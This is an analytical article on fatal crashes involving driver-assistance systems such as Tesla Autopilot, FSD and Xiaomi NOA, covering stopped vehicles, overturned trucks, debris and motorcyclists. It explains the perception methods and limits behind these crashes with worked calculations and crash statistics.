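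Carmakers respond that drivers are supposed to watch the road. After the Culver City findings, Tesla said that Autopilot "repeatedly reminds drivers of their responsibility to remain attentive" and that drivers using it were safer than those driving without assistance (Fortune, 2019). Ford called BlueCruise "a convenience feature designed in accordance with industry standards", according to Claims Journal's *NTSB Holding Hearing on Two Fatal Ford Hands-Free Crashes* (2026).

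Good evidence supports their argument. At Culver City and San Antonio, other drivers had just avoided the obstacles that the Tesla and the Ford hit. The Genesis driver in Philadelphia also avoided the stopped cars, although she then lost control and hit the barriers. The NTSB concluded that an attentive driver at Culver City could have avoided the crash or made it less severe. Before the truck came into view, such a driver could have seen the police car's flashing lights and noticed that the vehicle ahead had slowed to an average of about 12 mph.

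Drivers need time to react. The NTSB cites a simulator study by Horrey and Wickens in which a hazard appeared about 2.5 seconds from collision, just after the driver had looked back at the road. Drivers who had looked away for less than 1.1 seconds responded in 1.5 seconds on average, and none crashed. Those who had looked away for more than 1.6 seconds took 2 seconds on average and crashed more often.

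At Culver City, a driver who took two seconds to respond could still just have stopped with full braking. At highway speed, there may be too little time. If a cut-out reveals a stopped vehicle three seconds ahead of a car doing 71 mph, a driver who responds in 1.5 seconds and brakes at 0.9 g will still hit it at about 37 mph, unless there is room to steer around it. The argument is strong for the EA22002 crashes in which the hazard was visible for five seconds or more, but weaker for fast cut-outs.

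It also assumes that the driver's attention does not depend on what the car does. The Culver City driver said he had been drinking coffee and eating a bagel. Autopilot had not detected his hands on the wheel for the last 3 minutes and 41 seconds, but at the low speeds of that traffic it would not have warned him until ten minutes had passed.

NHTSA found the same weakness on a larger scale. In 135 crashes where it could identify the driver's response, 82% of drivers braked less than a second before impact or not at all. Drivers had crashed despite meeting Autopilot's requirements for staying engaged. NHTSA considered this misuse foreseeable and concluded that Autopilot's checks on drivers' attention were weak and that its design encouraged drivers to trust it too much.

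Even if Autopilot makes driving safer overall, as Tesla claims, that would not show that the system can handle stopped vehicles. Tesla's published crash rates generally include only crashes that set off airbags or similar devices. People also use Autopilot largely on highways, which have fewer crashes per mile than city streets, so a simple comparison of rates makes Autopilot look safer than it is.

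In December 2023, Tesla recalled all its US cars with Autopilot. The remedy was meant to make driver warnings more effective and reduce confusion about which functions were on, not to improve the car's ability to detect a stopped vehicle. When NHTSA closed EA22002 in April 2024, it opened a new inquiry into whether the remedy worked.

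## Overturned trucks, barriers and road debris

Cars and fire trucks stopped in a lane belong to categories that detection software learns to recognise. From 2020, several crashes drew attention to obstacles that fit no category, or fit one but were in an unfamiliar position, such as trucks lying on their sides, a concrete roadwork barrier and a steel ramp on a freeway. Software that uses a fixed list of labels can miss such objects completely. Other methods look for obstacles without classifying them, but they work much better for trucks than for debris.

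### Four crashes from 2020 to 2025

On June 1, 2020, a delivery truck overturned on National Highway 1 in Taiwan at 6:35 a.m., according to a Taiwan News report collected in the AI Incident Database. It came to rest across the two left-most lanes (The Drive, 2020), and about five minutes later a Tesla Model 3 drove into its roof in daylight and clear weather. Traffic-camera video showed only one apparent attempt at braking, just before impact (Gizmodo Australia, 2020), although the same cameras showed another vehicle slowing and driving around the truck. According to Fox News' *Tesla smashes into overturned truck while on Autopilot, report says* (2020), the Tesla's driver was unhurt and told emergency responders that Autopilot was on, which is the main evidence that the system was active.

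Another Model 3 hit an overturned semitrailer truck on Interstate 210 in Fontana, California, at about 2:30 a.m. on May 5, 2021. The truck had been on its side for five minutes, according to ABC7's *Fatal Tesla crash on 210 Freeway near Fontana prompts investigation* (2021). The Tesla's driver died, and the car seriously injured the truck driver and a motorist who had stopped to help.

The evidence is mixed on whether Autopilot was engaged in the Fontana crash. The California Highway Patrol said on May 13 that it was, but said a day later that it had yet to confirm this, according to InsideEVs' *CHP Said Autopilot Was Engaged In Fatal Tesla Crash, Denied It Later*. The Wall Street Journal later reported in a video, transcribed by VoiceTube, that Autopilot was on. Tesla responded that the car had warned the driver 19 times to keep his hands on the wheel and had started braking before impact.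 Those warnings suggest that he used Autopilot during the trip but do not establish that it was on when the car crashed.

The third crash killed three students in Anhui province on March 29, 2025. The car, an SU7 electric sedan from the Chinese electronics company Xiaomi, was using Navigate on Autopilot (NOA), Xiaomi's Level 2 system for highways, which also changes lanes and takes ramps. Barriers at a roadwork site diverted traffic into the opposite carriageway. According to the company's account in Zhang (2025), *Xiaomi Auto Denies Claims 'Spontaneous Combustion' Caused Fire*, NOA was driving at 116 km/h (72 mph) when it warned of an obstacle and began to slow. The driver took over about a second later, and the car hit a concrete post at about 97 km/h (60 mph). Xiaomi's data therefore confirm that NOA was on when the car detected the obstacle, but not at impact. In August 2026, *卖车时叫“智能驾驶”，出事后为什么只剩“辅助驾驶”？*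 (2026), from the Chinese business site 虎嗅网, still left the cause to the official investigation.

In September 2025, two Tesla enthusiasts set out to test Full Self-Driving (FSD) by using it to cross the United States. About 60 miles into the trip, their Model Y hit a steel ramp at 76 mph. The ramp had been visible for about eight seconds, according to Carscoops. Electrek notes that their video shows the driver with his hands off the wheel. Press reports agree that FSD was on, but they rely on the occupants' video, not on data from the car. The repairs cost $22,000, according to *Tesla Fan Attempts Coast-To-Coast FSD Drive* (Dnistran, 2025).

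Four crashes are too few to show how common such failures are. The Wall Street Journal pieced together 222 of the more than 1,000 crashes that Tesla had reported to NHTSA, and found 31 in which a car on Autopilot failed to stop or yield for an obstacle ahead. These 31 accounted for the most serious injuries and deaths among the 222, but they also include crashes involving ordinary stopped vehicles.

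### How a closed-set detector treats an unlisted object

A closed-set detector can report only the categories it learned in training. It first converts the image into a grid of numbers that represent features such as edges, textures and wheels. At each position it proposes a box and calculates a raw score for every category, and in many designs one for "background" as well. It then converts the scores into probabilities:

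probability of a category = e^(its score) ÷ sum of e^(score) over all categories

The software discards any box whose highest category score is below a threshold, and merges boxes that overlap heavily, because they usually surround the same object.

The table applies the formula to invented scores for two views of a truck.

| Category | Upright truck: score | Upright truck: probability | Overturned truck: score | Overturned truck: probability |
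|---|---|---|---|---|
| Truck | 6.0 | 97.5% | 1.5 | 32% |
| Car | 2.0 | 1.8% | 0.5 | 12% |
| Pedestrian | −1.0 | 0.1% | −1.0 | 3% |
| Background | 1.0 | 0.7% | 2.0 | 53% |

With a threshold of 50%, the network draws no box around the overturned truck. With a threshold of 30%, it draws a box with low confidence, which may be too low to trigger automatic emergency braking (AEB). The probabilities must add up to 100%, so the network cannot report a large object of an unknown kind.

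Training can make this worse. Engineers label the listed objects in each training image, and everything else counts as background. If a ladder lies unlabelled on the road in some of those images, the network learns to treat ladders as background.

Trucks are on the list, but the roof of an overturned box truck is as blank as the side of the trailer at Williston and looks nothing like a truck's rear. At Fontana there were lights, but in unusual positions. An expert who reviewed the video and partial data for the Wall Street Journal cited the crash as an example of software that had not been trained on images of an overturned double trailer.

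A wrong label can also produce a wrong distance estimate. Some systems estimate distance by comparing an object's height in the image with the typical height for its category. A box truck might be 4 m tall and 2.5 m wide. On its side it is 2.5 m tall, so a system that uses the 4 m figure will place it at 1.6 times its true distance, for example at 96 m instead of 60 m.

The overturned trucks' unfamiliar shape probably doesn't fully explain the Taiwan and Fontana crashes. Both trucks were stationary, and both crashes happened before Tesla began removing radar from its cars, so the radar faced the usual difficulty of telling a stopped vehicle from a bridge. A Tesla also hit the fire truck in Culver City, which was upright. Separating the two causes would require testing the same car against an upright truck and an overturned one in the same place.

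### Finding obstacles without naming them

Free-space estimation reverses the task. Instead of learning what every obstacle looks like, a network learns what drivable road looks like and labels each pixel as road or not road. The software then works up each column of the image from the bottom until the road ends. On a flat road, the distance to that point is

distance = focal length in pixels × camera height ÷ rows below the horizon

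An overturned truck hides the road behind it, so a system can detect that the visible road ends there even if it doesn't recognize the truck. For a camera 1.4 m above the road with a focal length of 2,000 pixels, road that ends 40 rows below the horizon in the image ends 70 m away. But a shadow or a patch of fresh asphalt may also look like the end of the road, and a grey steel plate may look like more road.

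Measuring depth avoids some of these mistakes because it can distinguish a flat shadow from a raised object. One way to measure it is to compare images taken as the car moves. Suppose the top of a 15 cm object 50 m ahead and a mark on the road 56 m ahead appear in the same row of the image. After the car moves 10 m, the object's top has dropped 12.5 rows and the road mark only 10.9. Software can use this difference of less than two pixels to detect that the object stands above the road. Points straight ahead also move least in the image, so this method is weakest for objects in the car's path.

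Lidar, which measures distance by timing laser pulses, also works in the dark. It gives the right distance to a truck's roof even if no neural network recognises the roof. Tesla's chief executive, Elon Musk, has dismissed lidar as expensive and unnecessary.

An occupancy network combines these ideas in three dimensions. It works in four steps:

1. The software divides the space around the car into small cubes.
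2. A neural network extracts features from each camera image and uses the cameras' positions to assign them to the cubes.
3. For each cube, the network estimates the probability that something fills it. Engineers often train this step against lidar measurements, even for cars that will carry only cameras.
4. The planning software checks whether any filled cubes lie in the car's path.

These steps don't require the network to classify the object, although many networks also do so. The network still learns from examples, so it can fail on an unfamiliar surface, but the description "solid" fits far more objects than "truck" does.

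The second step depends on well-aligned cameras. A former Tesla employee who labelled training images told the Wall Street Journal that an object correctly placed in one camera's view could be six feet too far forward or back in another's. The Journal also obtained raw data from a 2021 Autopilot crash near Los Angeles. One camera picked up a wrecked pickup truck on the road but another did not, and the car hit the truck at full speed.

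### Two seconds of warning in the Xiaomi crash

The Xiaomi crash shows that a car can detect an unlisted obstacle and still hit it if detection comes late and the emergency brakes do not respond to it. The standard SU7 had 11 cameras and one radar but no lidar, according to KrASIA. An industry insider told the outlet that the car's software used an occupancy network together with a bird's-eye view, which merges the camera images into one overhead map. The insider said such systems can detect objects up to about 100 m away on a highway but become much less reliable beyond 60 m.

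The warning came about 64 m from the obstacle, as the Chinese newspaper report *三问小米SU7惨烈车祸* (2025) puts it, which fits that description. At 116 km/h, 64 m is two seconds of travel. It is also almost exactly the distance the car needed to stop with hard braking:

32.2² ÷ (2 × 9) + 0.2 × 32.2 ≈ 64 m

Full braking at the moment of the warning could therefore have narrowly prevented the crash. If the driver had braked fully half a second later, the car would have hit the post at about 61 km/h, and after a one-second delay at about 86 km/h. The SU7's driver braked at only 31% of full pressure while steering left, KrASIA reports, but by then even full braking could not have stopped the car in time.

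AEB did not activate. The car's speed was within the system's working range of 8 to 135 km/h, but Xiaomi said that AEB responded only to vehicles, pedestrians and two-wheelers, and not to obstacles such as traffic cones, water barriers, rocks or animals. Another function had detected something in the road and started to slow the car, but AEB, which could brake hardest, was limited to those three categories. Xiaomi said that comparable systems in the industry worked similarly. Limiting the categories avoids many false alarms, but at a roadwork site it also removes the last automatic protection.

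Chinese regulators treated the wider problem as a defect. *Xiaomi Auto to Recall Third of Delivered SU7 Amid ADAS Safety Risks* (Wu, 2025) reports that Xiaomi recalled 116,887 standard SU7s in September 2025 for a software update. The regulator said that NOA might not adequately recognise, warn about or handle certain extreme situations. A draft national standard published the same week included a highway roadwork test similar to the crash. The final standard, GB 47955-2026, takes effect on January 1, 2027, and adds track-test scenarios to those in the equivalent UN regulation, according to 新京报's *《智能网联汽车 组合驾驶辅助系统安全要求》强制性国家标准正式发布* (2026).

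### Anomaly detection and its benchmarks

Anomaly detection keeps the list of categories but adds a score for how badly they explain each part of the image. The simplest score is

anomaly score = 1 − highest probability

In the invented example, the upright truck scores 0.03 and the overturned one 0.47. In practice this score works poorly, because networks often assign high confidence to kinds of objects that were not in their training data and low confidence to the edges of ordinary cars. Later methods train the network on unrelated objects as well, so that it spreads its probabilities evenly across the categories for them.

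Pinggera and colleagues (2016) created *Lost and Found*, an early test of road hazard detection, by placing objects such as boxes on roads and labelling more than 2,000 images from a pair of cameras. Their method measured depth from the difference between the two views and could detect obstacles as low as 5 cm from 20 m away. That was a strong result for such small objects, but a car can stop within 20 m only if it is travelling at about 39 mph or less.

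*SegmentMeIfYouCan*, a benchmark by Chan and colleagues (2021), has one track for unfamiliar objects anywhere in the scene and another for obstacles on the road. The table gives results for the obstacle track. Average precision is higher when a method ranks obstacle pixels above harmless ones. The last column gives the share of harmless road pixels that a method flags when its threshold is low enough to catch 95% of obstacle pixels.

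| Method | Average precision | Harmless pixels flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Highest-probability score, as above | 15.7% | 16.6% |
| Training on unrelated objects (2021) | 85.1% | 0.8% |
| RbA, which looks for pixels that every known category rejects (2023) | 95.1% | 0.08% |

The improvement is large, but 0.08% still matters for a braking system. If the road fills 500,000 pixels of an image, 400 of them will be false alarms. A piece of debris 1 m wide and 15 cm high covers only about 170 pixels at 60 m, so a cluster of false pixels could easily look like a real obstacle. Tracking over several images would remove some of these clusters. Pixel scores also give more weight to large, nearby objects, so the benchmark has separate measures that count whole objects.

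A 2025 successor, *Spotting the Unexpected* by Nekrasov and colleagues, adds lidar and continuous driving sequences, so researchers can measure how detection changes with distance more directly than they can with pixel scores on single images.

### Why small debris remains difficult

The ramp in the FSD crash was in view from about 270 m, but at that distance it covers very few pixels in a camera image. The table assumes an object 1 m wide and 15 cm high, the same 2,000-pixel focal length, a lidar with beams 0.1 degrees apart vertically, and a car at 76 mph.

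| Distance | Time to collision | Size in the image | Gap between lidar beams | What braking can achieve |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 270 m | 8.0 s | 7 × 1 pixels | 47 cm | Gentle stop |
| 125 m | 3.7 s | 16 × 2 pixels | 22 cm | Stop with firm braking (5 m/s²) |
| 75 m | 2.2 s | 27 × 4 pixels | 13 cm | Stop with hard braking (9 m/s²) |
| 35 m | 1.0 s | 57 × 9 pixels | 6 cm | Impact at about 57 mph |

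At 125 m, the lidar beams can pass above and below the object. By the time it is several pixels high and reliably crosses a beam, only hard braking will stop the car in time. A camera with a narrower view enlarges distant objects but covers less of the road on bends. Occupancy networks have a similar problem with resolution. A region 100 m long, 20 m wide and 4 m high contains 125,000 cubes with 40 cm sides. A flat piece of steel fills only a small part of the bottom layer, which also contains the road surface. Cubes with 10 cm sides would describe it better, but the network would have to process 8 million of them.

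Even after detecting debris, the software has to judge whether it is dangerous. A plastic bag and a steel plate can fill the same cubes. The passenger in the FSD car was watching the ramp closely but at first thought it looked like roadkill, according to Futurism. Height also matters, because a car with 15 cm of clearance can straddle a 12 cm plank but not an 18 cm one. At 75 m, the 6 cm difference is less than two pixels.

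Radar can help tell metal from plastic, but a steel plate lying flat reflects most of the signal forwards, away from the car. Movement sometimes helps too, because a plastic bag often flutters or slides in the wind.

A system could respond cautiously before identifying the object. Slowing at 1.5 m/s² for three seconds would take a car from 76 to 66 mph and cut its hard-braking distance from about 71 m to 54 m. It would also give the software more time to identify the object and the driver more time to look. If the next lane were empty, the car could move over. Responding this way by mistake does much less harm than braking hard for a bag, but drivers would soon get annoyed if the car slowed for every dark patch on the road.

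FSD also failed to avoid road debris when Edmunds tested a 2026 Model Y with the latest software in 2025, and the tester had to steer around it, Jalopnik reports.

Tesla later publicised a successful crossing in *A Cross Country Trip with Full Self-Driving (Supervised)* (2026), which describes a drive of more than 2,700 miles from California to South Carolina with no interventions. Driving that far in ordinary traffic is a considerable achievement, but it is weak evidence about how the system handles debris. A car that needed an intervention every 900 miles on average would still complete about one in 20 trips of 2,700 miles without any. Tesla also does not say whether the car encountered anything like the ramp.

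## Motorcyclists struck from behind at night

Within 51 days in the summer of 2022, three Teslas on Autopilot hit motorcycles in the dark, killing all three riders. The crashes did not fit earlier patterns. Developers train detectors to recognize motorcycles as a standard category, and a motorcycle in traffic usually moves at close to the speed of the cars around it, so radar can distinguish it from a bridge or a sign. Safety advocates suspected that Autopilot had a particular weakness with motorcycles, but later details showed that the three crashes had little in common.

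### Five deaths from 2022 to 2025

The table includes two later deaths, both in daylight.

| Place and time | Light | Road and Tesla's speed | Driver assistance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Riverside, California, July 7, 2022, 4:47 a.m. | Dark | Freeway carpool lane, speed not reported | Autopilot |
| Draper, Utah, July 24, 2022, 1:09 a.m. | Dark | Freeway carpool lane, 75–80 mph | Autopilot |
| Boca Raton, Florida, August 26, 2022, 2:11 a.m. | Dark | Approach to a traffic light, 104 mph | Autopilot, with the accelerator fully pressed |
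| Near Monroe, Washington, April 19, 2024, 3:42 p.m. | Daylight | State highway, stop-and-go traffic | FSD, with the accelerator pressed |
| Moraine, Ohio, July 23, 2025, about 8:15 p.m. | Daylight | Intersection, 49 mph | Autopilot or FSD |

In the Riverside crash, the Tesla probably never touched the rider. AP's *US agency probes Tesla crashes that killed 2 motorcyclists* (2022) reported the California Highway Patrol's first statement that a Model Y and a Yamaha V-Star had collided and the rider had come off. The Highway Patrol later told McFarland, in *Tesla Autopilot's safety questioned after latest fatal motorcycle crash*, that the rider had already hit a dividing wall and fallen, and that the Tesla hit the motorcycle as it lay on the road. McFarland also reports that Autopilot was active, which the police had not confirmed in August. A motorcycle on its side in the dark is low, still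 and an unfamiliar shape, so this crash is more like the debris crashes than like a car running into a rider.

The Draper crash is the clearest case of a Tesla on Autopilot hitting a moving motorcycle from behind. The driver told police at the scene that Autopilot was on and that he had not seen the rider. According to The Salt Lake Tribune's *Tesla and other 'self-driving' cars are changing Utah roads* (2024), the motorcyclist crossed a double white line into the carpool lane while slowing down, possibly to reach the shoulder and help a stalled car. The district attorney, Sim Gill, declined to press charges after investigators learned that the car had detected the motorcycle and started braking nearly a second before the driver did. Gill said "the system did what it was supposed to do."

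That conclusion depends on how much room the Tesla had, which Gill did not give. If the Tesla was doing 77 mph and the motorcycle 50 mph, hard braking from about 10 m away would have prevented the collision. If the motorcycle had slowed to 30 mph, the Tesla would have needed about 29 m, or 1.4 seconds before impact. Gill also said that the car reacted sooner than a human could have, but the family alleges in its lawsuit that the driver was too tired to drive and was relying on Autopilot. The family also alleges that the rider signalled for several seconds before moving over, and that the car's cameras "should have identified the hazard" (quoted in Claims Journal, 2024). An attentive driver might have started to slow when the signal came on.

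The driver's actions explain most of the Boca Raton crash. Boca Post's *Boca Raton Lawyer Facing Charges For Last Year's Deadly DUI Crash* (2023) reports that the Tesla's computer recorded the accelerator at 100% and a speed of 104 mph as the motorcyclist slowed for a yellow light. The driver's blood alcohol was 0.211, more than two and a half times the legal limit. Press reports quoted in flyingpenguin's *FL Tesla Kills Motorcyclist, Owner Pleads Guilty to Homicide* say that the speed limit was 45 mph and that he later pleaded guilty. Tesla's report to the government listed Autopilot as engaged, but carmakers must report any crash in which the system was on at any point within the 30 seconds before it. Because the driver was flooring the accelerator, the crash is very weak evidence about whether the car's software can detect a motorcycle.

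Federal data for that spring and summer include a second motorcycle death in Florida. Krisher (2022) counts this death in *Tesla cars involved in 10 of the 11 new crash deaths* but does not describe it.

The Monroe crash took place on a spring afternoon, so darkness cannot explain it. The driver told a state trooper that he was using Autopilot and had looked at his phone, as Fortune (2024) reported that week. Three months later, the Washington State Patrol established from the car's event-data recorder that the system was in fact Full Self-Driving, according to Fortune (2024). The motorcyclist had stopped in traffic. *Lawsuit*, an article on the consumer site CarComplaints, describes the car's records:

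1. The car did not detect the driver's hands on the wheel and sounded a warning.
2. The driver pressed the accelerator, which overrode the speed that cruise control had chosen.
3. The car still detected no hands and gave another warning, this time with a visual alert as well.
4. The car detected a likely collision and AEB began to brake.
5. The driver's foot on the accelerator overrode AEB.

The driver's hands had been off the wheel for at least 77 seconds. Police arrested him on suspicion of vehicular homicide, but prosecutors had not charged him when the family's lawsuit was reported. The car detected a hazard, but the account does not include the time between detection and impact, so it is unclear whether FSD would have stopped for the motorcycle if the driver had kept his foot off the pedal.

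The crash in Moraine killed the rider of a three-wheeled motorcycle about 45 minutes before sunset. Local news described the other vehicle only as a sedan. Electrek's *A Tesla killed a motorcyclist on Autopilot/FSD, Tesla's own data confirms* (2026) matched the place, month, time and death to a report Tesla filed with NHTSA, in which the company marked its driver assistance as "Verified Engaged". The public record does not establish which vehicle had the right of way or which part of the motorcycle the car hit, so it doesn't confirm Electrek's view that the death is part of a pattern of Teslas hitting motorcycles from behind or failing to yield to them.

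*Tesla Autopilot Kills Motorcyclist, Sparks Investigation* (Kotoski, 2022) reports that NHTSA sent special investigation teams to Riverside and Draper. But the agency's two April 2024 closing documents on Autopilot do not discuss motorcycles separately.

### The loss of radar

Tesla was switching from radar and cameras to cameras alone when the 2022 crashes happened. Safety advocates told AP that this had hurt the cars' ability to detect things in the dark, but the cars' build dates fit that explanation poorly. Tesla left radar out of Model 3 and Model Y cars built after May 2021, according to Nedelea (2022), in *Tesla Investigated For Two Motorcyclists Killed In Autopilot Crashes*. The Draper car was a 2020 Model 3, as Common Tread's *Federal officials investigating two recent crashes involving Teslas that killed motorcyclists* (2022) notes. The Boca Raton car was also a 2020 Model 3, so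 both were built with radar. The Riverside car was a 2021 model and could have been built before or after the change.

A software update could have stopped an older car from using its radar, but nobody has published whether that had happened before the Draper crash, so the explanation remains a conjecture. NHTSA found that drivers reacted late or not at all in crashes involving every version of Tesla's hardware, which is hard to attribute to a missing sensor.

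### Small echoes, few pixels and lane position

A motorcycle reflects less radar energy than a car because it is smaller and has fewer flat metal surfaces. This matters less than one might expect, because the strength of an echo falls with the fourth power of distance:

detection range ∝ (reflecting strength)^(1/4)

If a motorcycle reflects a tenth as much as a car, a radar that can detect the car at 180 m can still detect the motorcycle at about 100 m. A car doing 77 mph needs only about 73 m to stop with hard braking, and much less to slow to the speed of a moving motorcycle. But a weak echo can still lower the software's confidence or be masked by a stronger one from a nearby truck. The physics is well established, but no investigator has shown that a weak echo contributed to any of these crashes.

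A motorcycle also looks smaller than a car in a camera image. With the 2,000-pixel focal length used earlier, a motorcycle 0.8 m wide covers 16 pixels across at 100 m, compared with 36 for a car. At night most of those pixels are black. Motorcycles are also rarer than cars in training images. McFarland's figures for pedestrians show how much darkness can matter. IIHS rated 19 of 23 vehicles "superior" or "advanced" at detecting pedestrians by day, but only four "superior" at night, when more than half earned a basic score or no credit.

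Lane position could delay braking even after the software has identified a motorcycle. Riders often keep to the left or right third of the lane, about 1.2 m from its center. A motorcycle there extends from about 0.8 to 1.6 m from the center, and the side of a car driving down the middle is about 0.9 m from it, so the two overlap by only 10 cm. At 50 m, an error of one degree in the measured direction to the motorcycle shifts its apparent position by 0.9 m, enough to place it wholly outside the car's path. The Draper rider had just moved over from the next lane and may well have been near the edge. This too is conjecture, since none of the accounts records the motorcycle's position in the lane.

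### Tail lamps mistaken for a distant car

The best-known explanation, from Ryan F9, a presenter for the motorcycling channel FortNine, is that the software might mistake a nearby motorcycle for a distant car. At night a camera may detect little of a vehicle except its lamps, and the motorcycles at Riverside and Draper were both cruisers, with low tail lamps set close together. RideApart's *Here's Why Tesla's Autopilot Might Have A Problem Seeing Motorcycles* summarises the explanation and stresses that it is only a theory.

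A camera can estimate the distance to a pair of lamps if the software assumes how far apart they are:

distance = lamp spacing ÷ viewing angle (in radians)

Lamps 0.3 m apart at a distance of 60 m span an angle of 0.3 ÷ 60 = 0.005 radians, or about 0.3 degrees. If the software takes them for the lamps of a car, 1.5 m apart, it calculates

1.5 m ÷ 0.005 = 300 m

which is five times too far. The table shows the error as a car approaches a motorcycle at a closing speed of 9 m/s (20 mph).

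| True distance | Apparent distance | Time to collision | Lamp spacing in the image | Growth in the next half-second |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 m | 500 m | 11 s | 6 pixels | 0.3 pixels |
| 60 m | 300 m | 6.7 s | 10 pixels | 0.8 pixels |
| 30 m | 150 m | 3.3 s | 20 pixels | 3.5 pixels |
| 15 m | 75 m | 1.7 s | 40 pixels | 17 pixels |

A motorcycle that seems to be 300 m away gives cruise control no reason to slow down. But the error should not affect the time to collision. If the software calculates the closing speed from its own distance estimates, that speed is also five times too high, and the two errors cancel:

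300 m ÷ 45 m/s = 60 m ÷ 9 m/s = 6.7 s

The deceleration needed to avoid a collision is the square of the closing speed divided by twice the distance, so the calculated value is five times too high. Software that used these figures would brake too hard.

The hypothesis therefore also requires the software to miss the growing gap between the lamps or discard it as an error. At 100 m this is plausible, because the gap grows by only a third of a pixel in half a second. The software might also reject the reading as implausible, because if the Tesla is doing 77 mph and seems to be closing at 100 mph, the "car" ahead must be reversing at about 24 mph. But by 30 m the lamps are spreading apart by several pixels every half-second, and hard braking needs only about 6 m to remove the difference in speed. The illusion could easily delay cruise control, but it is a weaker explanation for AEB failing to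 prevent a crash.

The height of the lamps in the image is another clue to distance. With a camera 1.4 m above a flat road, a motorcycle's lamp 0.6 m up and 60 m away appears 27 rows of pixels below the horizon, while a car's lamps 0.8 m up and 300 m away appear only 4 rows below it. The motorcycle should therefore look nearer. But a change of just over 1% in the road's gradient is enough to hide the difference, and at night the camera may not see the road well enough to correct for the slope.

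The crashes give the hypothesis little support. The Riverside motorcycle was lying on the road, so its lamps were not in their usual position. At Boca Raton the driver was pressing the accelerator. KayLeadfoot, who analyzed these deaths in the forum thread *TL;DR*, objected that many of the crashes happened in daylight and that the motorcycles were of several types. Of the crashes whose time is known, too few happened in daylight to call them "many", but the objection about type holds for Monroe, where the motorcycle was a sport bike with high-mounted lamps. In Draper, the remaining case, the car braked late, as the hypothesis predicts, but it would also have braked late for any vehicle that moved into its lane and slowed.

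A track test could settle the matter by repeatedly driving the same car towards a motorcycle target at night and varying the spacing of the target's lamps. Ryan F9 advises riders who see headlights coming up behind them at night to move from side to side in their lane. If the hypothesis is right, this might help, because software that places the motorcycle five times too far away will also calculate five times its actual sideways movement, which is more than a distant car would move within its lane.

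### Drivers who were tired, drunk or on the phone

Night may have affected the people supervising the cars more than it affected the cameras. The Boca Raton driver was drunk and the Draper driver was allegedly exhausted, and both conditions are more common at 2 a.m. than at 2 p.m. Checks on drivers' attention can also work less well in the dark. In 2022, Tesla used an ordinary cabin camera and measured force on the steering wheel, while General Motors and Ford used infrared sensors that can detect a driver's face in low light, according to McFarland.

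This explanation also fits the Monroe crash, where the driver was looking at his phone, and NHTSA's wider finding that Autopilot's checks on driver attention were too weak for what the system let drivers do. But it explains only why the drivers didn't intervene. Inattention alone doesn't explain why the cars hit motorcycles in particular, because an inattentive driver is just as dangerous to a stopped car.

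### Whether Teslas on Autopilot hit motorcyclists unusually often

Riders' groups had warned about motorcycle detection for years before 2022. Rob Dingman, president of the American Motorcyclist Association, told McFarland that riders used to hear "Sorry, I didn't see you" from drivers and now heard "Sorry, my car didn't see you." Michael Brooks of the Center for Auto Safety, a consumer group, called on NHTSA to recall Autopilot. Tesla had disbanded its press office and didn't respond to reporters. Its chief executive, Elon Musk, argued in September 2022 that Tesla's systems save lives overall. Krisher quotes him saying that deploying the technology is "very clearly safer than not deploying it."

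Neither side compared these deaths with the number that human drivers would have caused over the same miles, a comparison that would answer the question. NHTSA considers the crash rate on Autopilot uncertain because Tesla's data has gaps. A rough calculation can at least indicate the scale.

In 2022, 6,218 motorcyclists died on US roads. Suppose that one in 20 of them, or about 310, died because a driver hit them from behind. Americans drive about 3.2 trillion miles a year, so that would be about one such death for every 10 billion miles. The table applies this rate to three guesses at how far Teslas drove on Autopilot in the United States that year.

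| Miles on Autopilot | Expected deaths | Chance of at least one | Chance of at least two |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 billion | 0.1 | 9% | 0.4% |
| 3 billion | 0.3 | 25% | 3.5% |
| 8 billion | 0.8 | 54% | 18% |

The middle guess assumes that 830,000 cars each drive 12,000 miles a year, with Autopilot on for 30% of those miles. Krisher gives 830,000 as the number of Teslas with these systems on US roads. The highest guess assumes the 2.03 million cars that Tesla recalled in December 2023, with Autopilot on a third of the time.

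Draper and Boca Raton are the two known cases from 2022 in which a Tesla hit an upright motorcycle from behind. If both count, chance is an unlikely explanation unless the true mileage was near the top of the estimated range. If only Draper counts, deaths did not clearly exceed the number expected from the human figures. The Boca Raton driver was drunk. An estimate of how dangerous these cars are to motorcyclists should include that crash, because drunk drivers who trust Autopilot are part of the danger. A test of whether the software detects motorcycles should leave it out, but should also exclude drunk drivers from the human figures, which would lower the expected number of deaths.

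The calculation probably exaggerates how surprising the deaths were, because people began counting only after noticing a cluster. Three deaths of cyclists or road workers would have attracted attention in the same way. Also, the Riverside and Draper crashes both happened in carpool lanes, which federal law lets solo motorcyclists use unless a state obtains an exception. A car that spends much of its time in these lanes will encounter more motorcycles than the average car.

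Another approach, which doesn't require mileage, is to compare shares of deaths. Motorcyclists accounted for about 15% of US road deaths in 2022. Four of the 11 deaths (36%) in the batch of driver-assistance reports that Krisher describes were in motorcycle crashes. If each death had a 15% chance of involving a motorcycle, about 7% of batches of 11 deaths would include four or more in motorcycle crashes.

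Over a longer period the difference disappears. The website FuelArc found five motorcyclist deaths in NHTSA's data from 2022 to early 2025, Futurism reports. By autumn 2024 carmakers had reported 42 deaths in crashes involving Level 2 systems, according to The Salt Lake Tribune. The two periods don't match exactly, but five out of 42 is 12%, slightly below the national share. The four deaths Krisher reported and the one at Monroe also add up to five. If these are the same cases, only one more rider died in the two and a half years after the cluster, as one would expect if the summer of 2022 was partly bad luck. However, FuelArc may have missed some deaths, since the Moraine crash shows how easily such cases can go unnoticed.

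FuelArc also found that all five deaths involved Teslas, and that in four of them the front of the car took the impact. The fact that all five were Teslas is weaker evidence against the company than it seems, because Tesla files about 85% of the industry's reports of crashes with Level 2 systems, according to *Tracking the fatal Tesla Autopilot and FSD crashes hidden in its data* (Lambert, 2026). If each death had an 85% chance of involving a Tesla, there would be a 44% chance that all five did.

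Reporting rules distort comparisons between carmakers more than comparisons with human drivers. Most Teslas transmit crash data automatically, while many other companies learn of a crash only if a customer files a claim. NHTSA nevertheless concluded that this did not fully explain Tesla's higher numbers. Lambert, who is highly critical of Tesla, accepts that it probably also has the most miles driven with driver assistance. These gaps affect counts of deaths less than counts of minor crashes because police investigate nearly every road death, but a police report may not record that driver assistance was on.

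As with stopped vehicles, Tesla's overall safety figures are not enough to determine how well its driver-assistance systems avoid motorcyclists at night. By 2026 the company was claiming "85% less crashes", which Senator Markey's office questioned in a letter.

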